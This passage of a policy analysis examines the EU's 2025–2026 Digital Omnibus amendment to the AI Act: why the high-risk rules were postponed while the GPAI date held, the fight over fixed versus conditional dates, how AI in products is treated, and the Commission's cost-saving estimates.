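On the same day, the Commission opened a call for evidence on simplifying digital law, which drew 513 responses. Niestadt (2026) summarises them for the European Parliament's research service in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Several business representatives wanted the high-risk timetable revised, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need. Smaller companies asked for more guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, four and a half months after its spokesman had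 ruled out a pause.

### Why the GPAI date held

The code of practice for the GPAI rules was also late. It was due on 2 May 2025 but was still unpublished when the company heads wrote their letter. It came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the GPAI duties began.

By then the date could hardly be moved, because only an amending law could change it and Parliament and the Council would both have had to pass that law within a month. The later amendment on high-risk systems took eight months from proposal to publication, even under heavy time pressure.

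The GPAI duties also depended less on unfinished work. The duties are in the Act and the code is voluntary, so a provider could document its model and write a copyright policy without the code. The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for GPAI models, according to European Parliament Research, and refers providers to the code instead. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models, so the duties did not depend on authorities in 27 countries. The Commission also could not impose fines for another year, so a provider unsure how to comply ran a smaller risk than it would have under the high-risk rules.

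### The case against a delay

Shortly before the November proposal, a coalition of consumer groups, trade unions and digital rights organisations demanded in a public letter that the Commission halt any attempt to reopen the Act. Niestadt reports that the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay itself, among other changes.

Opponents of the delay mostly accepted that the standards were late but wanted a different remedy. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European organisations, argues that the Commission should have put its effort into guidance, resources, enforcement and timely standards. It points out that some of the Act's most important safeguards had not yet begun to apply. Because of the delay, a faulty CV tool could reject a job applicant in early 2027 before its provider has to meet the high-risk requirements.

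Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that researches lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of the standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts represented. The Commission replied that standardisation is a private, "market driven" activity in which its officials observe and advise but do not draft. It had earlier told the group that the department responsible held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

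The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had asked the Commission for more openness in the process.

The complaint is awkward for the companies because they cited late standards as a reason to delay the high-risk rules, and industry helps write those standards. But large companies can dominate a committee without deliberately slowing it down, and the complaint did not show that they had deliberately delayed the standards. Smith describes a very large task and quarrels over procedure, which are enough to explain much of the standards' delay.

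### Can a provider comply without standards?

Legally, providers can usually comply with the high-risk rules without standards, which are voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes that providers may instead interpret the Act themselves, with the help of guides or legal opinions. Most providers of Annex III systems, including the CV tool's provider, also assess their own systems and need no outside certificate. The missing standards would therefore not have kept the CV tool off the market in August 2026.

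Applying the high-risk rules before the standards were ready would have made compliance more expensive and less certain. A provider would have had to choose its own accuracy tests, justify them in its documentation and risk a fine if an authority disagreed. It might then have had to redo the work when the standard appeared. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, but a small one may decide not to sell the tool. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the new timetable to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

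But the difficulty could have kept some systems off the market. Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system on the Annex III list may assess the system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can write when standards are missing. If neither exists, the provider needs a notified body, and if none is available, it cannot lawfully sell the system. Annex I systems such as AI for surgical robots can face the same shortage of notified bodies, because the products they belong to need third-party assessment anyway.

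The Commission could have filled part of this gap with common specifications, which *Recital 121* of the AI Act describes as an "exceptional fall back solution". Following them gives the same presumption of compliance as following a harmonised standard. But drafting them would have meant solving the technical problems that had held up CEN and CENELEC. The Commission has instead been preparing guidelines, which don't give that presumption.

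Laura Caroli (2025), who worked on the Act for the Parliament during the negotiations, puts more weight on the member states in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*. She argues that standards are useful but not legally necessary, whereas the rules do need national enforcement structures. She is right about enforcement, but providers can comply without a national authority, and the first prohibitions applied for eighteen months before enforcement began. The lack of notified bodies was the more serious obstacle, though it affected only the systems that need outside assessment.

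The case for delay was therefore strong for biometric and Annex I systems, weaker for the many Annex III systems whose providers assess themselves, and weakest for deployers. For example, an employer using a high-risk CV tool must assign a competent person to oversee it and must tell staff if it is used on them. The legislature postponed both duties, although neither depends on a harmonised standard. The employer does need usable instructions from the provider to oversee the tool well.

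## How the proposed delay became law

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, eight and a half months before the first high-risk rules were due to start. Under its plan, the dates that are now law were the latest possible start dates, and the Commission could have decided to start the rules earlier. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and quickly agreed on them, but then nearly missed the August 2026 deadline because of a dispute about AI in products.

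### The Commission's conditional date

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the high-risk rules would have started six months (for Annex III systems) or twelve months (for Annex I systems) after the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Without a timely decision, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

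| Commission decision | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| None | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A Commission decision would have brought the rules forward only if it came before 2 June 2027 for Annex III systems and before 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. A decision on 1 March 2027 would have brought them forward by three months for Annex III systems and five months for Annex I systems. A decision on 1 September 2027 would have had no effect, because the six-month wait for Annex III systems would have ended in March 2028 and the twelve-month wait for Annex I systems in September 2028, both after the final dates.

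The mechanism could therefore start the rules early but could not delay them until the standards were finished. The European Commission gave businesses a different impression in *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), which said that companies would have to apply the high-risk rules only once the necessary tools and standards were in place.

The Commission would also have had wide discretion over what counted as adequate. Recital 22 of the proposal listed harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, but did not require all three. The Commission could have declared its own guidelines sufficient while CEN and CENELEC were still drafting the harmonised standards.

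### Conditional or fixed?

Supporters of a conditional date argued that companies need standards and guidance before they have to comply. Niestadt reports that SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates tied to both. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, also supported the link. Connect Europe and the GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place.

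CCIA Europe, the technology trade association that had called for a pause in 2025, wanted the dates fixed at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main argument for fixed dates is that companies can plan for them. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned within days of the proposal that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. Under the proposal, a provider of a CV-sorting tool would not have known in January 2027 whether its deadline was in August or December, and might have found out only six months ahead.

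Under the fixed dates, the rules can apply before the standards are ready, but this could also have happened under the final dates in the Commission's proposal. Neither version gave SME United what it wanted. Because the legislature fixed the latest dates proposed, companies don't have to comply earlier, but the rules also can't protect people earlier. Unless the Commission had been willing to rely on guidelines, the chance of earlier protection was probably small, since most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

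### Agreement on the dates, deadlock over products

Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on a Commission proposal, then negotiate a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) shows that the Council and the committees both chose fixed dates for the high-risk rules. The full Parliament approved its position on 26 March and talks began that day, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critique of the package by the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank. By then, the high-risk dates were no longer in dispute.

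The talks nevertheless broke down on 28 April, about twelve hours into what was meant to be the last session. The negotiators disagreed about AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, machinery and toys. Parliament wanted each sector's own law to govern these products, while the Council and the Commission wanted to keep them under the AI Act (Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*).

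Business groups had asked for the sectoral approach in March, warning of overlapping and possibly conflicting duties. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, saw reason to reduce overlap but warned that the change could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society organisations raised the same concern. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI standards work at CEN-CENELEC, hoped the structure of the high-risk rules would stay the same, because changing it would invalidate part of the basis for that work. The change was intended to help manufacturers, but it could have delayed the standards further.

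The breakdown put the postponement at risk even though both sides wanted it. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* pointed out during the deadlock that the rules for Annex III systems would start on 2 August 2026 unless the amending law was in force by then. Providers of existing image generators would also have had to mark their output from that day, with no extra time. The dispute was about Annex I systems, whose rules were not due to start until a year later, but it also held up the more urgent delay for Annex III systems.

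Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, as Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* reports. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. That vote took place on 16 June and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 June, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

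### What happened to AI in products

Parliament got the sectoral approach only for machinery. Suppose a factory robot uses AI to stop its arm when a worker comes too close. Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer would have had to comply with both the AI Act and machinery law. Now the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports.

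The deployer's duties in Article 26, such as assigning someone competent to oversee the system, are not on that list. Since most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, the factory that uses the robot may never have those duties. If the Commission misses its deadline, there could also be a gap during which the robot would have to meet the general safety requirements of machinery law but no AI-specific ones.

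Medical devices, toys, lifts and several other products stay under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit particular AI Act duties for these products where a sector's own law already gives at least equal protection. The Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls these acts implementing acts. The difference matters because Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period. If the Commission adopts one on the last permitted day, a maker of surgical robots may not know for certain which duties apply until February 2028, six months before those duties start.

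The legislature also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This could matter more to some manufacturers than the extra year, because a system outside the definition may never have to meet the high-risk requirements.

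### Marking and sandboxes

The legislature allowed less time than the Commission had proposed for adding machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Businesses had complained that adding marking to existing systems was expensive and technically difficult, so the Commission proposed to give generators already on the market until 2 February 2027, six months after the duty began. CCIA Europe asked for another six months. Parliament wanted to allow only three months, until 2 November 2026, and the final date was 2 December 2026. The Council's announcement calls this a three-month period, but it is four months, as recital 38 of the regulation confirms.

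Parliament and the Council also added the extra year for setting up regulatory sandboxes, which was not in the Commission's proposal. The new deadline, 2 August 2027, is four months before the rules for Annex III systems start, so the CV tool's provider should have at least a short time to test the tool under supervision before then.

### How much the delay was expected to save

The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to ensure AI literacy. Parliament and the Council kept a softer version of the duty, so the total does not apply to the law they adopted.

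The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the delay would save €68 million to €204 million. Commission staff started from an older estimate that the high-risk rules would cost providers between €100 million and €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. They assumed that both costs would be 34% higher without harmonised standards, which adds €68 million to the low total of €200 million and €204 million to the high total of €600 million.

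The 34% came from a survey of AI Pact companies, which had promised to follow parts of the Act early. The survey had 44 responses, but the percentages for this question are only possible if 15 or 30 respondents answered it. Of those who answered, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20 to 50%. The other 40% could not give a figure.

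The average is 34% if "more than 80%" counts as 80%, the other two ranges count at their midpoints, and companies that gave no figure count as expecting no increase. Without those companies, the average would be about 57%, and the saving would be between €113 million and €340 million. The true figure could also be lower, since companies facing the rules had a reason to stress their cost. The estimate is little more than a rough guess because there were so few answers.

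Commission staff also listed the saving as recurring every year. But standards reduce the extra cost whenever they arrive, with or without a delay, so the delay should save money only for the period in which the rules would otherwise have applied without standards. If important standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will face some of the extra cost then.

### Objections to the delay

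The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the formal study that usually accompanies a major proposal. It argued that the changes were technical and that there were no real policy options to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre objects that the Commission could at least have examined the risks of the delay for the people the rules protect. The think tank also criticises the staff document for counting the savings from the changes but not their possible costs. The Commission's argument looks weak after the negotiations, because Parliament and the Council rejected a conditional date in favour of a fixed one, and the Commission could have compared those two options.

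The missing assessment could matter in court. EU judges do not always require one, but the legislature must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The Jacques Delors Centre sees a risk of legal challenges to the package, especially to changes in data protection law that the Commission proposed separately.

The EU's data protection authorities worried that later dates could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. In the staff document, the European Commission accepted that the delay could postpone some of the Act's benefits for those rights. It considered this proportionate because applying the rules on time might have been practically impossible or extremely costly, which would have restricted the freedom to run a business. That argument is stronger for systems that could not have been certified in time than for duties that do not depend on standards.

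Before the proposal, consumer groups and some standards bodies had warned that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The Jacques Delors Centre points out that companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent money and might now have to spend more. The Commission argued that the requirements would stay largely the same, so most of the preparation should still be useful. A provider that has tested its CV tool for bias can use the results in 2027. But it has lost its head start, and a competitor that launches an untested tool before the cut-off may be exempt for as long as the design stays the same.

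Another criticism was that the amendments would delay the rules without making them much easier to follow. After the April talks failed, Bertuzzi (2026) warned in *AI Act amendments show limits of EU digital simplification agenda* that they could damage legal clarity and the EU's credibility without greatly reducing the burden on companies. The deal in May settled the dates. It also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act with product safety laws, and to request standards that cover both. The guidelines and standards should help manufacturers, but they do little for the CV tool's provider, because those safety laws don't cover its product.

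### Could the dates move again?

The telecoms associations still don't have the year they requested between the standards and the rules, and unfinished standards could again become an argument for delay. In recital 40, the legislature urged the Commission to have support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays", but set no consequence for failure.

Another postponement would need a new amending law. If that took eight months, as the 2026 one did, the Commission would have to propose it by early April 2027 to stop the rules for Annex III systems from starting that December. The proposal could follow from the "digital fitness check", a review of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws, which the Commission planned to complete in the first quarter of 2027. A proposal later that spring would probably come too late to change the December date but could still delay the rules for Annex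 I systems.
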